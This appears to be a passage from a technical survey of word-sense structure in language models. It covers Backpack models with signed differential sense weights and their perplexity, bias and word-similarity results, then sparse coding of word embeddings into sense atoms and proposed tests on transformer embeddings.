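In the invented "river bank" example, no positive weights could raise the probability of "money" above 0.73, because sense 2 always added at least 3 to the logit of "water". With $\lambda = 0.5$ and the same sense vectors, the model could give river 2 a weight of 1 and bank 2 a weight of −0.5, which adds only $3 - 2 = 1$ to "water". If it also gave bank 1 a weight of 1 and river 1 a weight of −0.5, the logits would be 4 for "money" and 0.5 for "water", and the probability of "money" would be 0.97.

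The general argument concerns the set of outputs a model can reach. Suppose there is one sense number and the text consists of two words with sense vectors $u$ and $v$. Softmax weights can produce only points on the line segment between $u$ and $v$. The point $1.5u - 0.5v$ is on the same line but beyond $u$, so it is out of reach. With signed weights, the total is $1-\lambda$ instead of 1, but the model can make up for this by learning longer sense vectors. Dividing the weights by $1-\lambda$ (for $\lambda$ below 1) gives coefficients $a_j$ that satisfy

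$$\sum_j a_j = 1, \qquad \sum_j \max(-a_j, 0) \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$$

Reaching $1.5u - 0.5v$ requires a negative part of 0.5, so $\lambda$ must be at least $1/3$. At $\lambda = 1/3$, the weights are 1 and $-1/3$, and dividing them by $2/3$ gives 1.5 and −0.5.

Skianis and colleagues checked this on an artificial task with six tokens. The model had to output the first token's vector $u$ after the first token, and $1.5u - 0.5v$ after the second, where $v$ is the second token's vector. With one sense per word, the softmax Backpack had a squared error of 0.275, while the differential Backpack's error was zero to numerical precision. But with more senses, the softmax Backpack can imitate subtraction. If every word's first sense vector is 1.5 times its target vector and its second is −0.5 times it, the model can output $1.5u - 0.5v$ by putting the first sense's weight on the first word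 and the second sense's on the second word. Training did not find this solution with two senses. With four, the softmax Backpack's error fell to 0.092, and with 16 both models solved the task.

Negative weights helped language models most with 16 senses per word, although by this argument they should help most when there are few senses. After 8,000 training steps, the differential rule lowered perplexity from 34.6 to 33.3 with four senses per word (3.8%), from 30.4 to 28.8 with 16 (5.0%), and from 28.0 to 27.0 with 64 (3.4%). The geometry is correct, but it doesn't explain the size of the gain in a real language model, as Skianis and colleagues acknowledge.

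### A ladder of rules

The full comparison includes several other rules. The strictest is one-hot selection, where all the weight for each sense number goes to a single word. The loosest lets the weights be any real numbers. Cog Attention, which Lv and colleagues developed for standard transformers, produces negative weights in another way. *Integral Transformer* (2025) describes the method as taking the softmax of the absolute values of the scores and then giving each weight the sign of its original score. Skianis and colleagues also trained versions with a small feed-forward network after the weighted sum, which makes the prediction non-linear in the sense vectors.

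The last column shows how far the separate contributions of the sense vectors, added together, are from the model's actual logits.

| Model | Perplexity, WikiText-103 | Relative error of the decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot selection | 31.58 | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Unconstrained weights | 26.67 | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Cog Attention | 24.72 | $4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Softmax (original Backpack) | 24.60 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
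| Softmax, then feed-forward network | 23.97 | 0.67 |
| Difference of two softmaxes | 23.52 | $6 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Difference, then feed-forward network | 23.09 | 0.66 |
| Transformer, 8 layers (51M parameters) | 23.38 | |
| Transformer, 14 layers (70M parameters) | 21.09 | |

Unconstrained weights can express anything that softmax weights can, but they do worse, so the softmax constraint must make training easier, at least within 20,000 steps. The differential rule seems to loosen the constraint by the right amount.

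Switching from softmax to the differential rule introduces a second set of weights and a learned factor as well as negative weights, so Skianis and colleagues tried to separate their effects. Adding the two sets of weights instead of subtracting them gave a perplexity of 24.30, which is 28% of the differential rule's improvement over softmax. Multiplying a single softmax by a learned positive factor gave 24.51, or 9% of the improvement. They conclude that roughly three quarters of the improvement comes from the negative weights.

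Cog Attention is no better than softmax, even though 39% of its weight is negative. Under Cog Attention only the absolute values of the weights sum to one, whereas the differential rule also fixes the sum of the weights themselves, at $1-\lambda$. Negative weights seem to help only with something like that second constraint. Each of these controls was trained only once, though the differences are larger than the variation between softmax runs (standard deviation 0.12).

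### Where the Backpack's cost comes from

The differential Backpack's perplexity is 2.43 higher than that of the 14-layer transformer, which has about the same number of parameters. The feed-forward network after the sum removes 0.43 of this gap, or 18%. Skianis and colleagues conclude from this that little of the gap comes from keeping the prediction linear in the senses.

They attribute the rest to depth. The Backpack's contextualization network has only 8 layers, because much of its parameter budget goes to producing the sense vectors. A standard transformer with 8 layers has a perplexity of 23.38, which is 2.29 higher than the 14-layer one's and only 0.14 lower than the differential Backpack's. So using the differential Backpack instead of the 14-layer transformer raises perplexity about as much as removing six of the transformer's layers.

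The first conclusion seems solid for this kind of non-linearity, but the second is less certain. The 8-layer transformer has 27% fewer parameters than the Backpack. Forcing every prediction through fixed vectors may do harm, which the Backpack's 19 million additional parameters make up for, and the comparison can't distinguish this from a constraint that does no harm. Skianis and colleagues say that the two transformers only give upper and lower bounds on the harm. The feed-forward network doesn't settle the question either, because it receives only the weighted sum, so the hidden states still affect the prediction only through the weights. Adding the last hidden state directly to the sum would test how much harm this restriction does.

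Some of the disadvantage that Skianis and colleagues measured might disappear with longer training. Their softmax Backpack is 1.22 worse than the 8-layer transformer, whereas Hewitt and colleagues' Backpacks matched or beat transformers of the same depth as the Backpacks' contextualization networks. Hewitt and colleagues trained on about 40 times as many tokens and observed that Backpacks converge more slowly than transformers.

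### Subtraction in a standard transformer

Using differential attention throughout a standard transformer of 70 million parameters hardly changed its perplexity, which went from 21.09 to 21.00. Using it inside the contextualization network of the differential Backpack raised that model's perplexity to 24.78. Skianis and colleagues had predicted that the benefit would be specific to the sense layer, because a standard transformer already has other ways to subtract.

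*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives a clear example from GPT-2 Small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favour repeating "love". A head near the end of the network attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. The attention weight is positive, so the decrease comes from the head's OV map. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, the attended token is among the ten whose logits this map lowers most.

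A Backpack's sense vectors can also lower logits, but with softmax weights the context can't reverse a vector's effect. A transformer could reverse it with another head that has the opposite OV map, or with a feed-forward layer that does the subtraction.

However, the evidence that transformers gain nothing from signed weights comes from small models. *Differential Transformer* tested models with 830 million to 13 billion parameters and found that they needed only about 65% of the parameters or training tokens of ordinary transformers to predict equally well. *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (Kong, Jang and Kwak, 2025) attributes such gains partly to the negative weights, and also to less redundancy between heads and easier training. Positive weights may therefore restrict large transformers too.

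Kong and colleagues also found that differential attention usually spreads over more words, which doesn't fit the noise-cancelling account very well. The differential Backpack shows the same pattern at its sense layer, where only 49% of the weights are close to zero, compared with 66% in the softmax Backpack.

### Larger models

The advantage of the differential rule shrinks as the models grow. The two larger sizes trained on 13.1 billion tokens of OpenWebText.

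| Parameters and data | Softmax Backpack | Differential Backpack | Improvement | Transformer of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M, WikiText-103 | 24.60 | 23.52 | 4.4% | 21.09 |
| 170M, OpenWebText | 23.84 | 23.15 | 2.9% | |
| 350M, OpenWebText | 20.48 | 19.96 | 2.5% | 18.02 |

At 70 million parameters, the new rule closes 31% of the gap between the Backpack and the transformer, and at 350 million it closes 21%. The Backpack results for the two smaller sizes are averages over three random seeds, and the improvement at both sizes is far larger than the variation between seeds. The 350-million-parameter results come from single runs. The smallest models also had a shorter training run on different text, so size alone does not explain the decline from 4.4% to 2.9%. The learned $\lambda$ averages between 0.84 and 0.88 at all three sizes, so the larger models subtract about as much as the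 smaller ones, but they benefit less from it. The second set of weights slows training by 12 to 16%.

### Predicting the effect of a removal

Skianis and colleagues tested whether the decomposition is exact by deleting sense vectors from the sum. At each of 300 positions, they found the ten word and sense number pairs that contributed most to the logit of the correct next token. They removed these pairs one at a time and compared the change in the logit with the calculated contribution. For all the linear rules, the two agreed to about one part in a million.

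With a feed-forward network after the sum, the calculated contribution was typically wrong by almost half, though the ranking of the contributions was still roughly right (rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.82). Adding the network improved perplexity by only about 0.4 to 0.6 points.

The agreement in linear models follows from the algebra, so it mainly confirms that the program works as described. The finding that few vectors matter is more informative. Removing the top ten combinations together from the differential Backpack lowered the log-probability of the correct token by 3.7, which divides its probability by about 40. Removing ten random combinations lowered it by 0.01. A text of 512 tokens can have up to 8,192 combinations, so a small part of the sum accounts for much of the correct token's probability.

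### "Rock" and "bank"

The softmax Backpack mixes geology with music in its vectors for "rock". The differential Backpack has one vector with "Rocks" and "canyon" among its top words and another with "garage", "punk", "gig" and "pop", which is much closer to how a dictionary divides the word's senses.

Both models have one sense vector for "bank" that favours financial words and another that favours words about rivers. Skianis and colleagues compared the weights on these vectors at the position of "bank" in one sentence about a river and one about finance.

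| Model and sense of "bank" | Weight in river context | Weight in financial context |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, finance | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Softmax, river | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Differential, finance | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Differential, river | −0.10 | −0.50 |

If the river vector gives "river" a score of 4, a weight of −0.50 lowers its logit by 2. This divides the odds of "river" against a word with a score of zero by about 7.4, compared with ignoring the vector. Skianis and colleagues describe this as the model cancelling the wrong sense of the word.

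The description fits the financial sentence better than the river one. In the river sentence, the river vector still has a negative weight, so it counts slightly against river words where they should be most likely. Other vectors presumably outweigh it. It is also unclear how much there was to cancel in the financial sentence, because the softmax Backpack gives its river vector a weight of only 0.06 there, which would add just 0.24 to a word with a score of 4. The differential Backpack does respond to the context of "bank" in a way that the softmax Backpack can't, but the evidence comes from one word in two sentences.

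### More senses that track relatedness

The tests of word similarity cover many more words. On WordSim-353, the new rule spread information about relatedness over more senses but hardly improved the best one. With 64 senses per word, the number of senses with a correlation above 0.6 rose from 8 to 37, and with 16 it rose from 6 to 9. The best single sense's correlation rose from 0.72 to 0.74 with 64 senses and from 0.70 to 0.73 with 16.

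Skianis and colleagues argue that the 37 senses are not near copies of each other, because a word's sense vectors are nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.14. This shows that the vectors make different words more likely, but they could still contain the same information about similarity. For example, if each sense number applied a different rotation to one underlying vector per word, a word's sense vectors could be at right angles while every sense number gave exactly the same similarity between any two words. So the rise from 8 to 37 senses changes the sense vectors a lot, but doesn't necessarily mean that they have specialized in different meanings.

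### Does subtraction separate meanings?

If negative weights served mainly to cancel wrong meanings, the differential Backpack should be better at telling meanings apart. Skianis and colleagues tested this with the Word-in-Context dataset. Each item has two sentences containing the same noun or verb, and the task is to decide whether the word has the same meaning in both. The sentences are usage examples from WordNet, VerbNet and Wiktionary, which lexicographers chose to illustrate particular meanings (*WiC*, 2018).

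For each pair of sentences, Skianis and colleagues compared the model's representations of the word, such as the weights on its senses or the weighted sum, and predicted "same meaning" if the similarity was above a threshold. Accuracy was between 53% and 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. The differences between the softmax and differential Backpacks were within 1.7 standard errors, and the type that scored higher at 70 million parameters scored lower at 170 million.

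This doesn't count for much against the differential Backpack, because even the hidden states of the contextualization networks reached only 56 to 58%. Models of this size may simply be too weak for the test. The task also gives no list of meanings to choose from. *WiC is Not WSD* (2026) points out that a model therefore has to settle for itself how finely to divide a word's meanings, and succeeds only if its divisions match those of human annotators. Sense vectors that divide words by what they predict could be useful to the model and still fail. (The negative weights alone did reach 55.3% in the larger model, which is probably better than chance, but this was one of several features tested.)

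In a second experiment, Skianis and colleagues tested the trained models' reliance on subtraction by setting the negative weights to zero without retraining and rescaling the remaining weights to keep their sum the same. Perplexity rose from 23.5 to 350 in the 70-million-parameter model, from 23.2 to 252 at 170 million, and from 20.0 to 376 at 350 million. A model trained without negative weights has a perplexity only about one point higher than the differential Backpack's. The increase therefore reflects how the sense vectors and weights developed together during training, not how useful subtraction is for predicting language.

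Based on the average figures for the smallest model, the rescaling also reduces the sum of a sense number's positive weights from roughly 0.8 to 0.15. This shrinks their contribution to about a fifth of what it was, which could account for some of the damage.

Even so, the damage isn't worst after ambiguous words, where it should be if subtraction mainly cancels wrong meanings. In the smallest model, the average loss rose by 2.45 after words with one meaning in WordNet and by 2.24 after words with eight or more. It rose most, by at least 3.0, after punctuation, word fragments and other tokens that WordNet doesn't contain. The larger models show the same pattern. Skianis and colleagues conclude that subtraction is a general part of how the model combines vectors, and that "bank" is only one example of it. This reading is sensible, and it means the cleaner senses of "rock" may be a side effect.

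### Reducing bias with negative weights

With signed weights, one can also try a stronger edit for gender bias, which is to give a gendered sense a negative weight instead of only reducing its weight. The sense then counts against the stereotypical pronoun. Skianis and colleagues tested this on 20 profession nouns in six sentence templates. For each noun, they chose the sense vector with the largest difference between its scores for "he" and "she". They measured bias as the average absolute value of $\log p(\text{he}) - \log p(\text{she})$, which is less sensitive to a few extreme prompts than Hewitt and colleagues' average of ratios.

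They also measured how much each edit changed the model's predictions for words that are not gendered. The table gives this side effect in brackets as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the predictions before and after the edit. A value of zero would mean that these predictions did not change.

| Model | Bias before | Gendered sense removed | Weight made negative |
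|---|---|---|---|
| 70M softmax | 1.14 | 0.98 (0.007) | 0.86 (0.030) |
| 70M differential | 1.77 | 1.58 (0.024) | 1.47 (0.095) |
| 170M softmax | 1.74 | 1.20 (0.052) | 1.19 (0.173) |
| 170M differential | 1.92 | 1.38 (0.015) | 1.16 (0.056) |
| 350M softmax | 1.29 | 0.96 (0.037) | 0.93 (0.233) |
| 350M differential | 1.49 | 1.16 (0.011) | 1.01 (0.042) |

At 170 million parameters, a negative weight reduces the differential Backpack's bias by 39.7%, compared with 31.4% for the softmax Backpack, and does less than a third as much damage. The result is similar at 350 million, with 32.5% against 27.7% and less than a fifth of the damage. At 70 million, the softmax Backpack does better. It loses about 25% of its bias, while the differential one loses about 17% and takes roughly three times the damage. Skianis and colleagues can't explain the reversal, and they have only one run at each size.

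The percentage reductions overstate the differential Backpack's advantage because it starts out more biased. The softmax Backpack reaches a similar final result without negative weights. At 170 million parameters, removing the gendered sense from the softmax model leaves a bias of 1.20 with damage of 0.052, while the best edit to the differential model leaves 1.16 with damage of 0.056. At 350 million, removal from the softmax model leaves less bias (0.96 against 1.01) and does slightly less damage (0.037 against 0.042). Someone who wanted the least biased model would have little reason to prefer the differential Backpack. The experiment is better evidence that a model trained with negative weights can use them with few side effects, while imposing them on a model trained without them mostly does damage.

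### The same text, different senses

The sense vectors changed with the weighting rule, even though the training text stayed the same. The differential rule separated two meanings of "rock" and more than quadrupled the number of senses that track relatedness. Under this rule, the similarity between two sentences' weighted sums also matched human ratings better (a correlation of 0.495 instead of 0.372), but a linear probe identified parts of speech from the sums slightly less accurately (81.5% instead of 84.4%).

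Both kinds of Backpack have river and finance vectors for "bank", senses that match human ratings of relatedness, and gendered senses for professions. These associations presumably come from the text, but the rule seems to affect how the model divides them among the available vectors. The list of senses therefore depends partly on the rule as well as on the language.

This argument has a gap, because some of the differences might also have appeared between two softmax Backpacks trained from different random seeds. If so, the rule would matter less, but the list of senses would depend partly on chance, and it would be no more a property of English than if it depended on the rule.

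In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) similarly found that sparse autoencoders with different designs recovered different concepts from the same data. A sparse autoencoder breaks each of a model's hidden states down into a sum of a few vectors from a long list. Some designs work best if a straight boundary separates each concept from the others, and another if all concepts occupy the same number of dimensions.

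The senses of one Backpack are therefore a poor checklist for what to look for in a standard transformer. A transformer might have fixed, specialized components for "rock" that don't match the original Backpack's, just as the differential Backpack does. It would be more informative to look for what the two Backpacks share, such as separate river and finance components for "bank".

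## Whether one word vector is a sum of sense vectors

The input embedding is the simplest place in a standard transformer to look for separate river and finance components of "bank". Arora and colleagues presented a theory and several experiments supporting the claim that a word's embedding is a sum of sense vectors, but only for older word vectors such as word2vec and GloVe. There is much less evidence for transformers.

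### From windows of text to a sum

"Tie" can mean an item of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something. Arora and colleagues imagine someone going through the whole training text and replacing each occurrence with "tie1", "tie2" or "tie3", depending on its meaning. Training on the relabelled text would produce a separate vector for each. They claim that the ordinary vector is approximately

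$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \alpha_1 v_{\text{tie1}} + \alpha_2 v_{\text{tie2}} + \alpha_3 v_{\text{tie3}}$$

where none of the coefficients is negative. The thought experiment determines what the parts are, so the claim could turn out to be false.

It is not obvious why it should be true, since training word vectors is a highly non-linear process. The argument starts from a simple model of how text comes about. Each short window of text has a topic, represented by a vector $c$ drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The topic then generates each word in the window independently, with probability

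$$\Pr[w \mid c] = \frac{\exp(c \cdot v_w)}{Z_c}$$

where $Z_c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Words whose vectors point in the direction of the topic are therefore more likely. From this model, Arora and colleagues derive that

$$v_w \approx A\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_{w_i} \;\Big|\; w \text{ is in the window}\Big]$$

where $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are the words in the window and $A$ is a matrix that is the same for every word. In other words, one can average the word vectors in each window that contains "tie", average the results over all such windows, and multiply by $A$ to get the vector for "tie".

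If 80% of the windows are about sport and 20% are about clothing, the average over all windows is 0.8 times the sport average plus 0.2 times the clothing average. Multiplying by $A$ preserves these weights, so $v_{\text{tie}} \approx 0.8\,v_{\text{sport}} + 0.2\,v_{\text{clothing}}$, with each meaning weighted by its share of the word's occurrences.

The averaging formula holds up well for GloVe vectors. Arora and colleagues estimated $A$ from two thirds of the vocabulary and predicted the vectors of the remaining third. The predicted and actual vectors had an average cosine of 0.94 to 0.96, compared with about 0.58 without the matrix. (They gave frequent words less weight in the averages.)

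### Merging two words into one

Testing whether a word's vector is a sum of its sense vectors requires knowing the true sense vectors. Arora and colleagues therefore chose random pairs of words and replaced both words in each pair with a single invented word throughout Wikipedia. Each invented word had two meanings, and the original vectors of the two words served as its sense vectors. They trained vectors for the invented words while holding all the others fixed, then compared each one with the frequency-weighted sum of the two original vectors.

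The average cosine between the trained and predicted GloVe vectors was 0.91 with 10 or 1,000 merged pairs, and 0.77 with 30,000 pairs, which made up about 90% of the vocabulary. For SN, another embedding method, it was 0.90 with 10 pairs and 0.72 with 1,000. These values are very high for vectors with 300 entries, since two random vectors of that size almost always have a cosine near 0.

Even with 10 pairs, though, the squared error was about 30% of the predicted vector's squared length. Suppose a word has two meanings, with sense vectors of equal length at right angles, and the rarer meaning accounts for 5% of its uses. The rarer meaning then contributes only about 0.3% of the squared length, so an error of 30% could easily hide it.

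Two random words are also less related than many real meanings of one word are. For real words, Arora and colleagues built a vector for each meaning from its definition and example sentences in WordNet. They then measured how close the word's own vector was to the subspace spanned by these sense vectors. The average cosine was between 0.72 and 0.76, depending on the embedding method. A random vector would have a cosine of about 0.1 with the span of three others, but this baseline is very easy to beat, because vectors built from any text about a word's meanings are likely to be close to the word's own vector. Comparing each word with the sense vectors of a closely related word would have been more informative.

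Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues (2019), in *Probing for Semantic Classes*, came closer to the original thought experiment. A link on the word "apple" in Wikipedia leads to either the fruit or the company, so they used such links to label nouns with 34 classes, such as food and organization. On 550 million tokens of text, they trained one set of vectors for ordinary words and another with a separate vector for each class of a word. They then tested how well a classifier could identify all of a word's classes from its ordinary vector or from two kinds of sum of its class vectors.

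The table shows results for 300-entry vectors trained with skip-gram, a version of word2vec. F1 combines the share of predicted classes that are correct with the share of true classes found. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing scores 0.273.

| Vector for the word | F1, linear classifier | F1, small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Sum weighted by frequency | 0.699 | 0.752 |
| Ordinary word vector | 0.745 | 0.787 |
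| Unweighted sum | 0.800 | 0.832 |

The ordinary vector does a little better than the frequency-weighted sum, both here and with the other vector sizes and a second training method. If the two vectors were identical, the first two rows would be the same. Rare meanings may therefore have slightly more weight in real word vectors than the theory predicts. The experiment doesn't settle this, because it compares how useful the vectors are to a classifier, not how close they are to each other.

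The unweighted sum does best, so a single vector can hold several meanings, and rare ones are lost mostly because their weight is low. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues conclude that ordinary vectors represent frequent meanings well and rare ones poorly. They also found that a classifier could predict from a word's vector alone whether the word had more than one class.

### Splitting a vector without labels

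Even if a word vector is a sum of sense vectors, one can't recover the sense vectors from it alone. Suppose the vector for "bank" is $(3, 4)$. This is the sum of $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$, but also of $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$. Any vector $a$ can be one part of a word vector $v$, because $v - a$ is then the other part.

The vectors of other words can help to choose between these splits. Suppose that the vocabulary also contains these four words:

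| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| shore | (2, 1) |
| stream | (4, 2) |
| loan | (1, 3) |
| cash | (2, 6) |

We now build all five words from two shared vectors, called atoms, using as few non-zero coefficients as possible. With the atoms $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$, "bank" needs two coefficients and the other words need one each, for a total of six. With $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, every word needs two, for a total of ten. No other pair of directions needs fewer than six, so the shared atoms determine the split of "bank" into a river part and a money part. But if we allowed three atoms, the third could point in the direction of "bank", and the total would fall to five without any split. The number of atoms therefore has to be much smaller than the number of words.

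This method is called sparse coding. Arora and colleagues look for atoms $A_1, \dots, A_m$ and coefficients $\alpha_{w,j}$ that minimize

$$\sum_w \Big\lVert v_w - \sum_{j=1}^{m} \alpha_{w,j} A_j \Big\rVert^2$$

while allowing each word at most $k$ non-zero coefficients. They used SN vectors with 300 entries, trained on 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, and found that about 2,000 atoms and $k = 5$ worked best. If $k$ is too large, some coefficients become so small that their atoms are indistinguishable from noise.

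One can read an atom by looking at the words whose vectors are closest to it. For "tie", the five atoms had these neighbours:

| Atom | Some of the nearest words |
|---|---|
| 1 | trousers, blouse, waistcoat |
| 2 | season, teams, winning |
| 3 | scoreline, goalless, equaliser |
| 4 | wires, cables, wiring |
| 5 | operatic, soprano, mezzo |

The opera atom is a mistake, and Arora and colleagues say the last one or two atoms often are. Two atoms are about sport, and none is clearly about fastening something. Like a Backpack's sense vectors, the atoms correspond more closely to the kinds of text a word appears in than to its dictionary definitions.

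When Arora and colleagues ran the algorithm from different random starting points, a large fraction of the atoms in one run had a very close match in the other. Most coefficients were positive, which fits the theory, even though the algorithm allowed negative ones. The researchers removed the roughly 100 atoms that had no recognizable meaning.

The number of atoms limits how finely the method can divide meanings. Khodak, Risteski and colleagues (2017), in *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings*, point out that 2,000 atoms are few compared with the number of meanings in WordNet, and that the atoms become repetitive beyond a few thousand. They had to add a second procedure, which looks for clusters of words close to both the atom and the word, to separate finer meanings such as Fox News and the film company 20th Century Fox.

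A different rule can also produce parts that are easy to interpret. Hanselowski and Gurevych (2019), in *Analyzing Structures in the Semantic Vector Space*, count a vector $\delta$ as part of a word vector $v$ if $\delta \cdot v \ge \lVert\delta\rVert^2$. The largest part shared by "November", "December", "September" and "May" was also part of the vectors for the other eight months, but of no other word's vector. The part shared by "hand" and "foot" belonged to nine words for parts of the body. They regard a word's meanings as a continuum divisible in infinitely many ways. Easily interpreted parts are therefore weak evidence that a method has found the true ones. The merged-word experiment is better evidence for the sum because it fixed the parts in advance.

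### Comparisons with people and with clustering

To compare the atoms with human judgement, Arora and colleagues designed a test they call a police lineup, which uses 200 ambiguous words with 704 meanings from WordNet. Each meaning is described by eight related words. For example, the description for the sports sense of "bat" is "used hitting ball game match cricket play baseball". The program receives a word and 20 such descriptions, of which 3.5 on average are correct, and has to pick out the correct ones.

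When the program chose four descriptions per word, 65% of its choices were correct, and it found 75% of the true meanings. Random choices would be correct 17.5% of the time. Graduate students who were not native English speakers performed about as well as the program. Because the atoms alone are too coarse, the program also compares each description with the word's whole vector, so the result doesn't show how much splitting the vector into atoms contributes.

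Other tests compared sparse coding with methods that learn several vectors per word by clustering its contexts. In one, a program receives about 40 short texts containing the same ambiguous word and groups them by the word's meaning. Two scores are standard because the F-score tends to favour few groups and the V-measure tends to favour many. The other methods in the table come from teams led by Neelakantan, Huang and Mu.

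| Method | V-measure | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 10.6 | 38.1 |
| Neelakantan and colleagues | 9.0 | 47.3 |
| Mu and colleagues, 2 groups | 7.3 | 57.1 |
| Mu and colleagues, 5 groups | 14.5 | 44.1 |
| Sparse coding, 2 groups | 6.1 | 58.6 |
| Sparse coding, 4 groups | 9.9 | 51.9 |
| Sparse coding, 5 groups | 11.5 | 46.4 |

With the right number of groups, sparse coding beats the first two methods on both scores and does about as well as Mu and colleagues' method.

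On a set of about 2,000 word pairs shown in context, sparse coding reached a correlation of 0.652 with human similarity ratings. Ordinary skip-gram vectors reached 0.622 and Huang and colleagues' method 0.657. Arora and colleagues list Neelakantan and colleagues' method at 0.567. That score is probably from the version that uses just the best-fitting vector for each word, which did much worse than the version that weights all of a word's vectors.

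Sparse coding is therefore competitive with clustering but not clearly better. This is still good evidence that word vectors have additive parts, because sparse coding gets its atoms only from word vectors that were not trained to separate meanings, while the clustering methods learn their sense vectors from the training text.

### Do transformer embeddings have the same structure?

A GloVe vector is a word's complete representation, while a transformer's input embedding is only the starting point for computing one. *Aligned at the Start* (2024), a study of how concepts group together in the input embeddings of large language models, calls these "base embeddings" to distinguish them from separately trained word vectors. Later layers can supply a meaning that the embedding lacks, so training doesn't force the embedding of "bank" to contain both its river and money meanings.

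Sharing one matrix between input embeddings and output scores, as GPT-2 does, also gives a reason to expect additive parts in word vectors. The probability of the next word $w$ is then proportional to $\exp(e_w \cdot h)$, where $e_w$ is the word's embedding and $h$ is the final hidden state. This has the same form as Arora and colleagues' model of text, with the hidden state in place of the topic. "Bank" should be a likely next word in some texts about rivers and some about money, and the sum of a river vector and a money vector could have a high dot product with both kinds of hidden state. But Arora and colleagues also assume in their derivation that one topic generates all the words in a window independently, whereas a transformer computes a new hidden state for every word. The similarity therefore makes the claim plausible for such models but doesn't prove it.

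Transformer embeddings contain information about meaning. In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) divided the 50,265 token embeddings of RoBERTa-base into 200 clusters. RoBERTa-base is a transformer that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. They inspected the clusters by hand and set aside 74, most of which contained only symbols and word fragments. In 67 of the remaining 126, the words clearly had related meanings. One had "funding", "money" and "investments" near its centre, and another had "river", "coastal" and "beach". This is strong evidence against the idea that embeddings are arbitrary labels and acquire meaning only in later layers.

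The clustering doesn't show that an embedding is a sum of meanings, because it put each token in only one cluster. "Bank" could share a cluster with "money" or with "river", but not with both. As Arora and colleagues note, this kind of clustering is the special case of sparse coding in which each word has one atom. A test of whether embeddings are sums of meanings would have to allow several atoms per token.

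Sparse autoencoders do allow this. *xSense* (2018) applied one to older word vectors and treated the vectors it learned as counterparts of Arora and colleagues' atoms. The general name for such methods is now dictionary learning, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces from early work on neural embeddings to transformers. Researchers have mostly used it on transformers' hidden states, but some autoencoders exist for input embeddings. Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* includes several for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and *gemma-scope-9b-pt-res* includes one kind for the 9-billion-parameter version. Google labels them experimental, and the description of the first collection doesn't cover how well they reconstruct the embeddings or whether they separate the meanings of ambiguous words.

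A good reconstruction would not be very strong evidence. In *jake mendel's shortform*, Mendel says that autoencoders trained on embeddings do "pretty well" but gives no figures, and he warns that the task is much easier than for other layers. A model has only one embedding for each token in its vocabulary but produces new hidden states for every text, so an autoencoder trained on embeddings has far fewer vectors to fit. In the extreme case, a dictionary with one atom per token would reconstruct every embedding perfectly but reveal nothing about whether it is a sum of sense vectors.

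Comparing with random models is especially important here because *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that measures of autoencoder quality are broadly similar for trained and random transformers.

Mendel proposes two experiments but reports no results for either. The first is to compute the best possible sparse decomposition of the embeddings at several points in training. If the remaining error shrinks towards zero, the sum is probably a real feature of the model and the error is just noise from training. The second is to train GPT-2 from scratch with random embeddings that never change, and measure how much worse it performs. If it performs almost as well, the model can't depend much on the structure of the embeddings.

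Rare meanings are the hardest case. In older word vectors, they have low weights and classifiers have trouble finding them. This could differ in a transformer, whose embedding may need only a faint trace of a meaning because later layers can amplify it. The merged-word experiment could test this directly. One could replace two words of very different frequency with a single new token, train only that token's embedding, and check whether it is close to a weighted sum of the two original embeddings. Because the frequencies are known, this would also show whether the rarer word gets more or less weight than in GloVe.

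### Parts of a vector and contributions to a prediction

Even if such experiments showed that transformer embeddings are sums of sense vectors, they would not show that transformers have sense vectors like a Backpack's. The sense vectors that Arora and colleagues describe add up to the word's vector. A Backpack's sense vectors contribute to the next-word prediction, and they need not add up to the word's embedding because the sense network is non-linear.

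A Backpack would predict poorly if each word's sense vectors summed to its embedding. When the text is just "bank", all the weights are 1, so the output is the sum of the 16 sense vectors of "bank". If this sum equaled the embedding $e_{\text{bank}}$, the logit of each word $w$ would be $e_w \cdot e_{\text{bank}}$. Only a word with a longer embedding could have a higher logit than "bank" itself, so the model would usually predict "bank" again.

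The two kinds of vector also differ in whether words share them. A clothing atom is a single vector that helps build the embeddings of "tie", "trousers" and many other words. A Backpack has a different vector for every word at each sense index, so sense 3 of "pizza" and sense 3 of "interest" play the same role but favour different words.

Either kind could therefore exist without the other. The embedding of "rock" might be the sum of a geology atom and a music atom, while each of a Backpack's sense vectors for "rock" mixes the two meanings, as happened in Skianis and colleagues' softmax Backpack. Conversely, the embeddings could in principle be arbitrary labels that the sense network maps to memorized, well-separated sense vectors. In practice, the two probably occur together to some extent, because a network shared by all words can generalize better if similar words have similar embeddings.

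### A direct test

There is a more direct way to find out whether a standard transformer's embeddings contain the information in a Backpack's sense vectors. One would train the two models separately on the same text with the same tokenizer, and then, for each sense number $\ell$, fit a matrix $M_\ell$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{w} \big\lVert M_\ell\, e_w - C(w)_\ell \big\rVert^2$$

where $e_w$ is the transformer's embedding of $w$ and $C(w)_\ell$ is the Backpack's sense vector. The sum should cover only part of the vocabulary. On the remaining words, one could check how often the predicted vector is closer to the correct word's sense vector than to any other word's. It would be important to keep forms such as "bank", "Bank" and "banks" together when dividing the vocabulary, since the matrix could otherwise succeed on "banks" just by having seen "bank". It is unclear whether anyone has run this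 test.

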